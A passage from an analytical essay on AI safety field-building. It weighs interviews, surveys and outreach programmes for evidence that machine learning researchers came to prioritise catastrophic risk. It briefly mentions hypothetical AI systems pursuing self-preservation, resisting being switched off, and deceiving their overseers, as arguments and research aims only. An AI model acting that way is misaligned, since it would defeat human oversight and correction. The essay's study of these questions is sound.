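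Researchers in adjacent fields were among the most receptive. More than 80 per cent of those working on robustness, security, privacy, fairness, interpretability or similar topics accepted the alignment argument at some point, compared with about 43 per cent of those in computer vision. This is mildly good news for the adjacent strategy, because the people closest to AI safety were not especially hostile to its more alarming arguments. It doesn't show that working on robustness made them receptive, since people who worry about AI going wrong may be more likely to choose robustness. The adjacent group also had only 17 members, one or two of whom may already have been working on long-term safety.

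### Half changed their beliefs, in some direction

On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees. (Gates didn't need to ask the other 11 for permission because they had already agreed to have their transcripts published.) The email asked three yes-or-no questions: whether Gates could publish an anonymous transcript, whether the interview had had a lasting effect on the person's beliefs, and whether it had caused any new actions in their work.

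Eighty-two of 86 people replied (95 per cent). Forty-two of them (51 per cent) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) reported a new action. Counting the four non-respondents as a "no" lowers these figures only to 49 and 14 per cent.

The wording of the questions matters much more. A "lasting effect" could be in either direction, and a researcher could truthfully report one if an hour spent criticizing the argument had left her surer that it was wrong. The answers fit this possibility well. Of the 47 respondents who had called the alignment argument valid, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 per cent of everyone else. With so few people, that gap could be due to chance, and Shermohammed and Gates took it as a sign that even unconvinced interviewees had found the discussion interesting. Either way, the 51 per cent can't be read as the share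 of people who became more worried.

"New action" is just as vague. If Lena had been one of the 12, she might have read a paper on alignment, mentioned the subject to her supervisor, added a sentence about safety to a grant application, or dropped image classifiers for a new project. Only the last would change her research topic, and the grant application would be relabelling. Nearly all the interviewees are anonymous, so outside readers can't check their publications to see which of these they did.

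### The people who sounded interested

Gates had also asked many interviewees, in various ways, whether they would work on alignment research. Their answers poorly predicted who would later report doing something.

| Answer during the interview | Replied to the later question | Reported a new action |
|---|---|---|
| No | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| Interested, with conditions | 11 | 0 |
| Already working on it | 2 | 0 |
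| No clear answer, often because Gates did not ask | 41 | 5 (12%) |

The numbers are too small to conclude that polite interest doesn't predict action, or that people who refuse are more likely to act. If all 82 respondents had been equally likely to act, there would have been about a one-in-six chance that none of the 11 interested people were among the 12 who acted.

The "no" group of 35 also includes at least five people who never refused. They took Gates to be asking about safety research in general, and answered yes because they already worked on something like robustness or privacy. The coders put them under "no" because they weren't working on long-term safety. Somebody already working on robustness could find a new action quite easy to take.

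Almost all of the interested researchers told Gates that they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Gates could suggest some reading in a single interview, but couldn't provide a grant or a supervisor who approved. The researchers who declined tended to say that they had other priorities or the wrong skills, or that they would want to see the problem in current systems first.

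Researchers' reports of whether they had changed their minds were more informative than their stated plans. Gates asked some of them whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview. None of the 19 who said no went on to report a new action, and those who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later. However, Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to change their minds.

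The study had no comparison group, so the only evidence that the interview caused any change is what the interviewees reported. ChatGPT's release gave many researchers another reason to think about AI risk, but it can't have affected these results because the follow-up had finished four months earlier.

It is less clear whether another interviewer would get the same results. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a post about the 11 shareable interviews, Gates compared the work to therapy, in which the relationship itself affects how open people are, separately from the arguments. Gates worried that young effective altruists think of researchers as impressionable people much like themselves. Gates thought that older researchers with established careers have more developed views of the world and need a real dialogue before they will change them. Gates was friendly, knew the arguments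 well, and had Stanford's name on the invitation, and an interviewer without those advantages might do much worse.

### Sounding more like safety

In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) described how this kind of conversation went when he was a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany. By his count, he talked to between 100 and 200 academics, depending on what qualifies as a conversation. Most were PhD students, and only a handful were professors. He met some of them while standing beside a poster headed "AI safety introduction - questions welcome" at events for young European researchers.

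He found that people took him less seriously if he opened with existential risk, and were more interested if he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what a neural network is doing or to keep control of a powerful one. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, one of the papers he recommended sending to academics afterwards, leaves existential risk out of its main text.

Hobbhahn's approach was safety-adjacent only at the start. Many of the conversations reached existential risk after half an hour, and a reader pointed out that the poster mentioned catastrophic outcomes. So his experience supports leaving catastrophe until later in a conversation, but not leaving it out altogether. Another reader objected even to the delay. He argued that if people present AI safety without its main worry, academics will go on confusing it with fairness or self-driving cars, a mistake Hobbhahn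 had found to be common.

In Hobbhahn's account, many people then asked how they could contribute, but often they were more interested in reframing their topic "to sound more like AI safety" than in changing it much. He admitted that he had once relabelled his own work this way, and he thought it understandable, because PhD students need publications and they knew that safety was a small field which other academics might not take seriously. He had more success offering projects close to people's existing work. For instance, a researcher who trained agents by trial and error could study how to design the rewards those agents learn from.

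Hobbhahn found that even people who agreed that AI safety was a really big problem, and knew that they could help, "rarely change their actions". He eventually stopped trying to convince anyone. Instead, he explained why some people work on safety, described a few realistic ways into the field, and hoped for the best. He knew of people who had entered the field because of these conversations, but didn't say how many. He later guessed that probably fewer than one person in ten meaningfully changes what they do, but this was after a year of talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so we can't use it to estimate how many researchers the earlier conversations brought into the field.

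This is Hobbhahn's recollection of his own conversations. He did not assign his openings at random, and he suspected that he had become more senior and better at explaining the subject over the same years in which AI became more impressive. Any of these may account for some of what he credited to technical openings. Still, his "rarely" is easy to reconcile with the 15 per cent who reported a new action to Gates, because most of those actions may have been small ones that Hobbhahn would not have counted or would never have heard about.

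### The reading that researchers liked best

Gates and Collin Burns, a member of the fellowship's 2021 class, tried to find out which written or recorded introductions would suit this audience. In a pilot study, they gave eight short readings and talks to about 28 randomly selected authors from major machine learning conferences. Participants went through all eight in the same order and rated how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it.

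The researchers liked the opening of *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, most by a clear margin. It contrasts an engineer's way of thinking about future AI, which starts from the problems of current systems, with a philosopher's, which starts from thought experiments. They liked Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI least. The ML Safety Scholars had read his written report on the same subject. The researchers commonly complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They wanted to hear from other AI researchers and see empirical evidence.

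Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and never explicitly claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so readers of the results soon objected that people may have liked the posts because they contained little to dislike. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish the posts and continue her career unaffected. Another suggested that researchers disliked the argument for existential risk itself, in which case presenting it better would not help.

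The reply was that an uncontroversial text can start somebody thinking. After a few months of noticing how unpredictably large models behave, a researcher might be more open to the argument about catastrophe, or might work it out on her own. Safety-adjacent framing rests on the same hope. A third reader feared that choosing arguments for their appeal instead of their truth would fill the field with people who had joined for bad reasons. The person defending the gentler approach answered that he had never suggested saying anything untrue.

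The pilot can't settle this, because it measured what people thought of the material, not whether it had changed their minds. Its results are also more mixed than the argument about Steinhardt suggests. One of the two runners-up was a talk by Gates that was entirely about alignment and existential risk. Participants may have rated the talk generously because Gates helped run the study. But the talk was also about interviews with researchers much like them, and Gates answered objections they were likely to have. An audience that dislikes philosophical arguments for existential risk may still sit through a candid discussion that takes its objections seriously.

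### Five minutes of reading

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did measure beliefs before and after reading. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 took part. Each was assigned at random to one of four short texts:

- an essay on alignment by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, which was also among the eight items in the pilot;
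- an older warning about technology in general, by the computer scientist Bill Joy;
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future;
- a magazine article on AI misuse that did not mention existential risk, as a control.

Readers liked Russell's essay best as an example of a plausible and convincing argument. But none of the texts had a clear effect. Average concern about catastrophic risk rose slightly after the reading, but the increase could have been due to chance, and people responded to a vivid story about superhuman AI much as they did to the control article.

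Field took the lack of movement as a sign that experts have robust worldviews. That might be right, but the experiment was too small to support a confident conclusion. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed all but a large difference between the texts. The readings also took under five minutes, whereas Gates had most of an hour with each researcher and could respond to what they said.

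The survey's other main finding was that experts who knew less about AI safety tended to be less concerned about it. Sixty-three per cent of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it, and only 21 per cent said they knew it well or fairly well. The term refers to the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue goals such as self-preservation whatever else they want, which is close to the second argument that Gates put to interviewees. Field suggested that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, and that better explanations could therefore help.

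The link is weak, though. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, so differences in one account for about 5 per cent of the differences in the other. Some of that may come from the AI safety researchers who made up 9 per cent of the sample, since they knew the vocabulary and were worried. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the readings might also have had more effect.

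Field's answers also show how little a general expression of concern can mean. Seventy-seven per cent of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. A researcher can consistently think that her profession should worry about catastrophe, that people exaggerate the danger, and that somebody else should do the work.

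### Three hundred calls

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered similar conversations, as one-on-one calls, to professors, engineers and other experienced machine learning professionals, particularly those new to AI safety. Arkose reported speaking to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96 per cent of people had only one.

In these conversations, the caller openly introduced existential and catastrophic risks from AI, related them to the person's own expertise, and then suggested suitable jobs, funding or research. People could then set goals for Arkose to check on, and 114 did. Arkose also introduced some of them to experts in their area. This was a sensible response to the conditions Gates's interviewees had set, since it offered people more to learn, concrete problems to work on and sometimes a source of funding.

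Of the people called, 52 per cent gave feedback, and 78 per cent of those said that the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Arkose had put the latter figure at 79 per cent in its May 2025 appeal for funds. Among everyone called, the share would be about 41 per cent (0.78 × 0.52) if all those who gave no feedback would have said no, and 89 per cent if they would all have said yes.

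The 41 per cent were predicting that they would get involved sooner. It would still be impressive if that share of busy professionals had changed their work, but people filled in the form immediately after the call, before they had time to do anything. They were also likely to be most enthusiastic then, and perhaps keenest to be nice to the person they had just spoken to.

The size of the acceleration matters too. In an earlier funding application, written after 223 calls, Arkose reported that 77 per cent of the 115 people who had left feedback reported some acceleration, most commonly by one to three months. Somebody who gets involved two months sooner would, by her own account, have got involved anyway. The call adds two months of work, which may be valuable from a senior researcher (Arkose called it a great outcome), but it doesn't change her priorities. Three people, or about 1 per cent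 of the 223, reported a "significant trajectory change", too large to express in months. They come closest to the conversions that field-builders hope for.

Arkose also sent a form six months after each call, which is a much better time to ask because people could report what they had done. On the first form they could only predict it. According to the same application, Arkose had received only 12 responses to the six-month form. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, though they may not have got them, and three had done research that they would not otherwise have done. Some of the 223 calls were too recent for a six-month form, and Arkose did not say how many it had sent. If 100 people had received one, the non-response bound would be 5 per cent for job applications and 3 per cent for new research.

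Arkose's results suggest that the effect of a call depends less on the interviewer than Gates had feared. Victoria Brook, whose background was in medicine and neuroscience, took over the calls from Gates in mid-2024. Of the 38 people who gave feedback on calls with Brook, 76 per cent reported some acceleration, almost the same as the 79 per cent for Gates. The response rate to cold emails fell from 2.9 to 1.7 per cent after the change, which Arkose attributed to Brook's British time zone and to having already approached the most promising names on its list.

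Most of the people Arkose emailed never replied, which limits what we can learn from the calls about researchers in general. Those emails led to 179 of the 311 calls and went to authors at the main conferences whom Arkose had selected as most likely to benefit. In the earlier application, Arkose said that about a third of its calls came through referrals from people and organisations interested in AI safety. Gates's paid, neutrally worded invitations in 2022 reached a less interested group, and 15 per cent of those who replied to the follow-up reported taking any action.

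Arkose closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It had asked for about $1,000 per call, and several funders had said it came close to their bar. Most gave little or no feedback. Arkose guessed that some were put off by the risk that a bad call would make a senior researcher less interested in AI safety. It had offered to share examples of people who found the calls actively unhelpful, which it believed were rare. When a reader asked whether it had tracked career changes and publications, Arkose shared some aggregate answers from the six-month form and said that privacy made it hard to publish individual successes. Funders could ask for more detailed results, including summaries of the calls that had gone especially well or badly, so they may have refused because of evidence the public doesn't have, or just because their budgets were tight.

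## Was it outreach or AI progress that made researchers worry?

Gates, Hobbhahn and Arkose all began with conversations and looked for their effects. In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy instead asked people who already worked on catastrophic risk how they had come to do so. Asya Bergal, now on the funder's field-building team, published some of the 2023 results in 2026.

### How people remember getting there

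For each survey, the team questioned a few hundred people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. One section asked respondents to list, in their own words, the four things that had most influenced their current career. Answers could be as personal as "my partner". The team sorted the answers by hand into categories that Bergal called somewhat subjective.

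| Influence named in 2023 | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Most of the common answers involve open discussion of catastrophic risk or ties to effective altruism. Yudkowsky, for example, has argued for about two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The published list doesn't include any robustness grants or Introduction to ML Safety.

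Bergal also collected eight career stories from people whose work she considers important. None of the eight started with an accepted technical problem and came to worry about catastrophe later. Hobbhahn advised opening with technical problems, but he himself started with *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI that someone handed him in his first week of university in 2015. He then studied machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, turned to AI risk after reading *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. These are hand-picked successes, so we can't infer from them how common each route is.

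### Why a missing route might still work

The team surveyed only people who had come to prioritize catastrophic risk, or nearly had, and left out the far larger number who had joined a university group or taken a robustness grant and then done something else. The survey can therefore estimate what share of the people it covered came by a given route, but not how likely that route is to lead someone to prioritize catastrophic risk. So it can't show that candid routes work and adjacent ones don't.

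The share of a programme's participants who go on to work on catastrophic risk can be very different from the share of people in the field who came through that programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 students attend candid university groups and 400 of them (2 per cent) end up working on catastrophic risk, while 50 researchers receive robustness grants and 5 of them (10 per cent) do the same. In a survey of all 405 people, about 99 per cent would have come through the groups and 1 per cent through the grants, even though the grants had five times the conversion rate. If 500 researchers had received grants and the same 5 had moved into the field, the grants' conversion rate would be only 1 per cent, but the survey results would be identical.

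MATS is a real example of this. Only 6 of the 329 respondents named it, yet between 36 and 90 per cent of the alumni of its first four programmes were doing alignment work in 2024. It appeared rarely in Bergal's table because it was new and small. The online AGI Safety Fundamentals course was named only 5 times, although BlueDot found 123 of its students from 2022 working on AI safety.

The sample also included policy staff and people who run workshops, who had little reason to enter the field through a robustness grant. A university group can hardly reach a professor who graduated twenty years ago. The question about adjacent framing mainly concerns researchers who already had a technical career when they first encountered AI safety, and Bergal did not publish their answers separately.

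Some respondents may also have come through adjacent routes that the table doesn't show. The rarest influences Bergal listed have five mentions each, so one that four people named might have been left out. Fourteen people named Open Philanthropy, and some of them could have meant a grant. Still, if many people had come to work on catastrophic risk through robustness funding, the answers from 329 respondents would probably show some sign of it. The absence is reasonable evidence that this was a minor route by 2023, at least among the people the funder knew about.

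That last condition also affects the 60 per cent figure. A funder is more likely to know about people who have been through programmes it funds. And an influence that somebody remembers as important may have made little difference, because candid outreach attracts people who are already worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50 per cent. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent.

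One of Bergal's stories suggests that AI progress can also make researchers worry. Adam, who now works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening but didn't expect it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined an AI safety reading group, where he made most of his close friends. He also became more convinced that the problem was urgent as language models kept getting smarter. The group may have influenced him a great deal, but so did the improvement in language models, which can't be credited to outreach funding.

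### Krueger's account

David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, gives AI progress a much larger role in his 2026 memoir. He recalls being surprised by how few AI researchers took up alignment out of curiosity. In his account, the field took it up because it was useful. Around 2020, only specialists could reliably get language models such as GPT-3 to do everything they were capable of, so methods for making models do what people wanted became worth a lot of money. Within a few years, most researchers accepted alignment as a core technical problem but still denied that it was an existential one.

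On the outcome levels, this counts as changing research topic without coming to believe that catastrophic risk should be a priority. It would also explain why several of the robustness grantees moved to language models.

Krueger dates serious concern slightly later. From 2021, and more so in 2022, professors who had been in the field as long as he had started telling him they were worried about human extinction and asking what they should do. He attributes this to the models' new capabilities. He is fairly unenthusiastic about adjacent framing, because he thinks the AI safety that entered the mainstream was a sanitised version without existential risk, and that the remaining taboo held back awareness of the danger. If he is right, adjacent framing helped make safety a respectable topic, but AI progress was the main reason researchers became worried.

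Krueger had argued about this with colleagues for years, so he was in a good position to notice a change. But newly worried researchers had more reason than others to seek him out, and he became a professor at about the same time, which may have made him easier to approach. Some of them may also have been worried for years and only then felt able to admit it. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement thought people were holding back. On the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* page, they explain that voicing concern about the most severe risks can be difficult and that they kept the statement short to help overcome this. Krueger says he initiated the statement and credits it with increasing other researchers' concern, so even his account leaves room for outreach, though this outreach stated the risk openly.

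The timing doesn't show whether outreach or AI progress made researchers worry. Open Philanthropy made its eleven robustness grants in 2021, and ML Safety Scholars and Gates's interviews followed in 2022, so outreach to machine learning researchers expanded in the same two years in which Krueger noticed the change. Some of the lasting effects that Gates's interviewees reported could have come from the models they were reading about that spring rather than from the interviews.

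### A median that hasn't moved

Surveys of the whole field don't depend on who chooses to talk to Krueger. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016, using almost identical questions each time. There were 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Grace reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2023.

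The typical author's answer did not change between 2016 and 2023, which neither explanation easily accounts for. In 2016 there was no GPT-3, and hardly any of the programmes in the earlier sections existed. Over the next seven years field-builders spent many millions of dollars and AI improved enormously. The last two surveys are especially useful because ChatGPT's release and the extinction statement both fell between them. In 2022, 48 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These figures show no sign of a large rise.

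Researchers had clearly noticed the progress. Between 2022 and 2023, the median year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. AI Impacts has since published the 2024 results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with "sooner than we thought" in the subtitle. One might expect researchers' risk estimates to have risen too, since experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* put the risk of a deadly AI catastrophe about five times higher in a world of rapid progress than in one of slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because society would have less time to adapt.

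A median may not show a large change among a minority of researchers, though. If a tenth of all researchers raised their estimates from 10 per cent to 50, the mean would rise by four percentage points and the median wouldn't move. On one version of the extinction question in 2023, the mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, so some people were giving very high answers. The professors who approached Krueger could be among them. AI Impacts also surveys people who have published recently, rather than following the same people over time. The field grew very quickly, so newcomers who had thought little about the subject could have offset growing worry among researchers already in the field.

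It is also unclear how concerned respondents who answered 5 per cent were. Grace looked separately at respondents who had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "little" or "very little" thought, some of whom could not remember thinking about them at all. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 per cent. She used this as evidence that worried people had not distorted the survey by being keener to answer it, and it is convincing evidence of that. But it also means that a researcher can arrive at 5 per cent with almost no exposure to outreach or the arguments. Some respondents may have meant little more than that they thought the outcome unlikely but could not rule it out.

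Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of the questions seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If he is right, all the percentages may be too high, but the trend should be less affected because the questions hardly changed. A bigger worry for the trend is that AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, but Grace says the answers on existential risk were similar.

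### What researchers worry about most

A person can think extinction from AI is quite possible and still worry more about something else. In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London asked people what worried them most about AI and let them answer in their own words. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam analysed 3,718 answers. Only 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk. The most common concern was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent.

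Some related answers fell into other categories. Another 4 per cent mentioned alignment and control, 2 per cent mentioned superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6 per cent had unspecified fears about safety and 1 per cent mentioned human disempowerment. Adding all of these gives 12 per cent at most. Some people who wrote about malicious use may have had a catastrophe in mind, such as an engineered pandemic, though Karanam found that few respondents described specific cases.

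This question gets much closer to whether researchers prioritize catastrophic risk than asking them for a probability does. By that standard, very few had come to prioritize it by 2024, after several years of outreach and rapid progress. But Grace puts the survey's response rate at 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for her 2023 survey. Without an earlier survey that asked the same thing, we can't tell whether 3.4 per cent was a rise or a fall. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the answers predate reasoning models such as o1.

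### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Krueger's account fits the best-known changes of mind better than it fits the surveys. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May Hinton left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and both men signed the statement on extinction.

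Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton gave AI progress as the reason for their worry. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that they had both revised their estimates of when AI might reach human level. They had thought it was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could be years or a couple of decades away.

Hinton and Bengio already knew the arguments for worrying about AI. In 2015 Hinton doubted that less intelligent beings could control more intelligent ones, but he told the New Yorker that he didn't expect such AI before 2070. In 2019 Bengio publicly debated Stuart Russell and LeCun on Facebook about whether an intelligent machine would resist being switched off. Hinton seems to have accepted much of the case for worrying years before he acted on it, and in 2023 he changed his mind about how soon it would matter. So earlier exposure to the arguments may have been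 necessary but not sufficient. However, both men encountered the arguments stated openly, and neither needed a safety-adjacent framing, such as a grant for robustness research, to learn about them.

LeCun watched the same models improve and knew the same arguments, but remained publicly dismissive of extinction risk. AI progress alone therefore can't explain why the other two became worried. LeCun thinks current language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence, so the progress they took as a warning gave him much less reason to revise his expectations.

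Outreach and AI progress also affect each other. Hinton changed his mind because of the models, and his warnings could then persuade other researchers. A follow-up survey might record "a famous scientist's warning" as the influence, although he would not have given the warning without the progress. Hinton and Bengio have both continued to warn about AI. In October 2026 they were among 22 scholars who warned that AI might soon compress a year of AI progress into five weeks, as reported in DeepTech's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026).

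### The worried in 2026

Concern appears to have since spread well beyond a few famous people. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result is hard to compare with the older surveys, since someone could want a slowdown because of unemployment or misinformation rather than catastrophic risk.

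In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace its development. The signatories were self-selected, so their number is weak evidence of what the average employee thinks. Their comments are better evidence of their reasons, and several of them cited the speed of progress. Stephanie Chan wrote that after a decade in AI, she is still surprised every few months by how fast it advances.

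Dawn Song, one of the eleven academics who received robustness grants in 2021, also commented, citing her own group's tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents found and exploited vulnerabilities in real software. Her stated reason is AI progress, but she could measure that progress first-hand because she works on security. Adjacent work might contribute to concern in this way, by putting skilled people among the first to see an alarming new ability. The 2021 grant probably made little difference in Song's case, because she had already been studying attacks on computer systems for many years.

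## How could the shift be measured properly?

To find out whether a course or grant changed researchers' priorities, someone has to record what they were doing and saying beforehand, check again later, and do the same for similar researchers who never took part. No course or funder described so far appears to have published such a comparison. Deciding what to record is also hard, because the obvious measures track different levels of outcome.

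| Measure | Outcome level it captures | How relabelling can corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Changed belief | "AI safety" can mean anything from self-driving cars to extinction, and respondents can often guess which answer the organiser wants |
| Job titles | Changed job | A company can rename a team, or hire somebody for a safety team purely for her skills |
| Publication topics | Changed research topic | A new abstract can move an old line of research into the safety category |
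| Stated motives | Catastrophic risk as the stated main reason | A grant call that rewards this motive will attract people who profess it |

Surveys are the only way to learn about beliefs that people haven't expressed in public, but they need careful wording. Asking "Did this grant increase your concern about catastrophic risk?" gives away the hoped-for answer. It would be better to start with an open question about why respondents work on their topics, and to mention catastrophe only later. The University College London survey took roughly this approach, and very few people mentioned existential risk unprompted.

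Job titles and publications can be tracked without survey responses, but publications are becoming a less complete record. As Transformer reported, AI companies and non-profits increasingly do the safety research that universities might once have done, and don't publish all of it. If Lena joined a company to study deceptive models and stopped publishing, a study based on papers would count her as a robustness researcher who had left the field.

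The most convincing evidence of a shift is a researcher giving something up for the work. Turning down a better-paid job, or continuing to study hidden behaviour after the grant for it runs out, is much stronger evidence than adding a paragraph about catastrophic risk to a paper's introduction. Even then, the researcher might just like the topic and not prioritize catastrophic risk.

### One paper, two codes

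Two coders could classify the same experiments differently. One could file the 2023 paper on attacking chatbots that Kolter co-wrote under robustness, as a version of the older attacks on image classifiers, and record no change of topic. The other could file it under catastrophic misuse, because a similar attack might one day get a model to help with a biological weapon, and record a move into safety.

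Interpretability research is just as ambiguous. Suppose Lena finds the parts of a language model that become active when it gives a false answer. She could have run the same experiment to help catch an AI that deceives its overseers or to help a customer-service chatbot make fewer mistakes.

These two kinds of paper, on interpretability and on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), make up most of the published field. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They were studying how often safety research deals with racism against Black people, but they also counted safety papers by topic. Of the 2,182 papers they classed as safety, 761 were mainly about interpretability and 422 about red-teaming, which together is 54 per cent. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, were about controlling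 AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. A strict coder and a generous one could therefore disagree about how to classify most of the field.

The definition of "safety" can also make researchers appear to change topics when they haven't. Silva and Oduro put the robustness of narrow systems, such as image classifiers, in a separate class, while attacks on language models can count as safety. A professor who moved her attacks from classifiers to chatbots might therefore be reclassified even if her reasons stayed the same. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, included robustness in safety, so their data could have counted the same professor as a safety researcher all along. They also sorted papers into safety and ethics by counting keywords, so rewording an abstract could change a paper's category.

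Blind coding would make it hard for raters who hoped that the grants had worked to favour the funded group. An assistant would remove the names, dates, affiliations and funding acknowledgements from each paper, then shuffle together papers by funded and unfunded researchers from before and after the grants. Raters might still recognise a famous paper or guess a date from the models it tests. They should code the topic from the methods and results alone, and only then read the introduction and code the stated motive. Coding the two separately would show when a researcher has relabelled her work, because her introductions would change over the years while her experiments stayed the same.

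Having several raters shows how much the codes depend on individual judgement. Raw agreement can mislead when most papers fall into one category, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat some of the coding. The two models had a kappa of 0.89 on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics. They agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper, but kappa was only 0.46 because they would have agreed about 72 per cent of the time by chance.

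That is worrying because a study of priorities depends on judging how central a concern is. But the coding may be better than the kappa suggests. A different statistic, less sensitive to lopsided categories, was 0.79, and human review supported the main model in 29 of the 34 disagreements reviewed.

### How far scientists usually move, and what it costs

Some change of topic is normal. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) compared researchers' mixes of topics in adjacent periods, on a scale where 0 means no change. The median was between 0.25 and 0.30 in all five subfields, which suggests that researchers change topics a little but mostly stick to what they know. Most major migrations between fields were into AI. Anyone following up robustness researchers should therefore expect some movement toward popular topics, with or without a grant.

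Paying scientists to move further from their earlier work is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health set aside money for particular topics. Of the roughly 20 million possible pairings of a scientist with a call for proposals, about 1 in 1,800 led to an application. Similarity to the scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the amount of money. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the results, reports that being in the top percentile for similarity has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

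Myers estimated that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a fairly small shift. In an example from Myers's appendix, it is roughly the gap between developing a vaccine for one virus and developing one for another, with both tested in rhesus monkeys. The change may also be temporary. The American Council on Science and Health, summarising the earlier version, reported that many researchers went back to their main interests once the award ended.

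The dollar figure probably doesn't carry over to machine learning. Biomedical laboratories often have instruments that cost more than $100,000 each, while a robustness researcher can reuse much of her code and hardware, though she would still have to learn a new literature and build a new reputation. The importance of similarity seems more likely to carry over, and it fits Hobbhahn's experience that academics preferred projects close to their existing work. Adjacent programmes therefore face a trade-off, because more people will make a smaller move, but it will be harder to distinguish from relabelling.

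Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, analysed millions of papers and patents and found that new work had less impact the further it was from the person's earlier work. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades. It applied even to scientists who switched to COVID-19 research, which was in enormous demand, so it may also apply to people who switch to AI safety, despite that field's popularity.

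The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version, praised the data but raised other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. It also questioned the use of journals to define research areas. Hill and colleagues measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals she cited in new work with those she had cited before. The objection is particularly serious for machine learning, where a researcher who moved from image classifiers to deceptive language models might still cite the same few conferences and so appear to have hardly moved. A study of safety researchers would have to use the text of their papers to measure distance.

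If some penalty does apply in machine learning, it adds to career lock-in, and publication topics would undercount changed beliefs even with perfect coding.

### Subtracting the background rise

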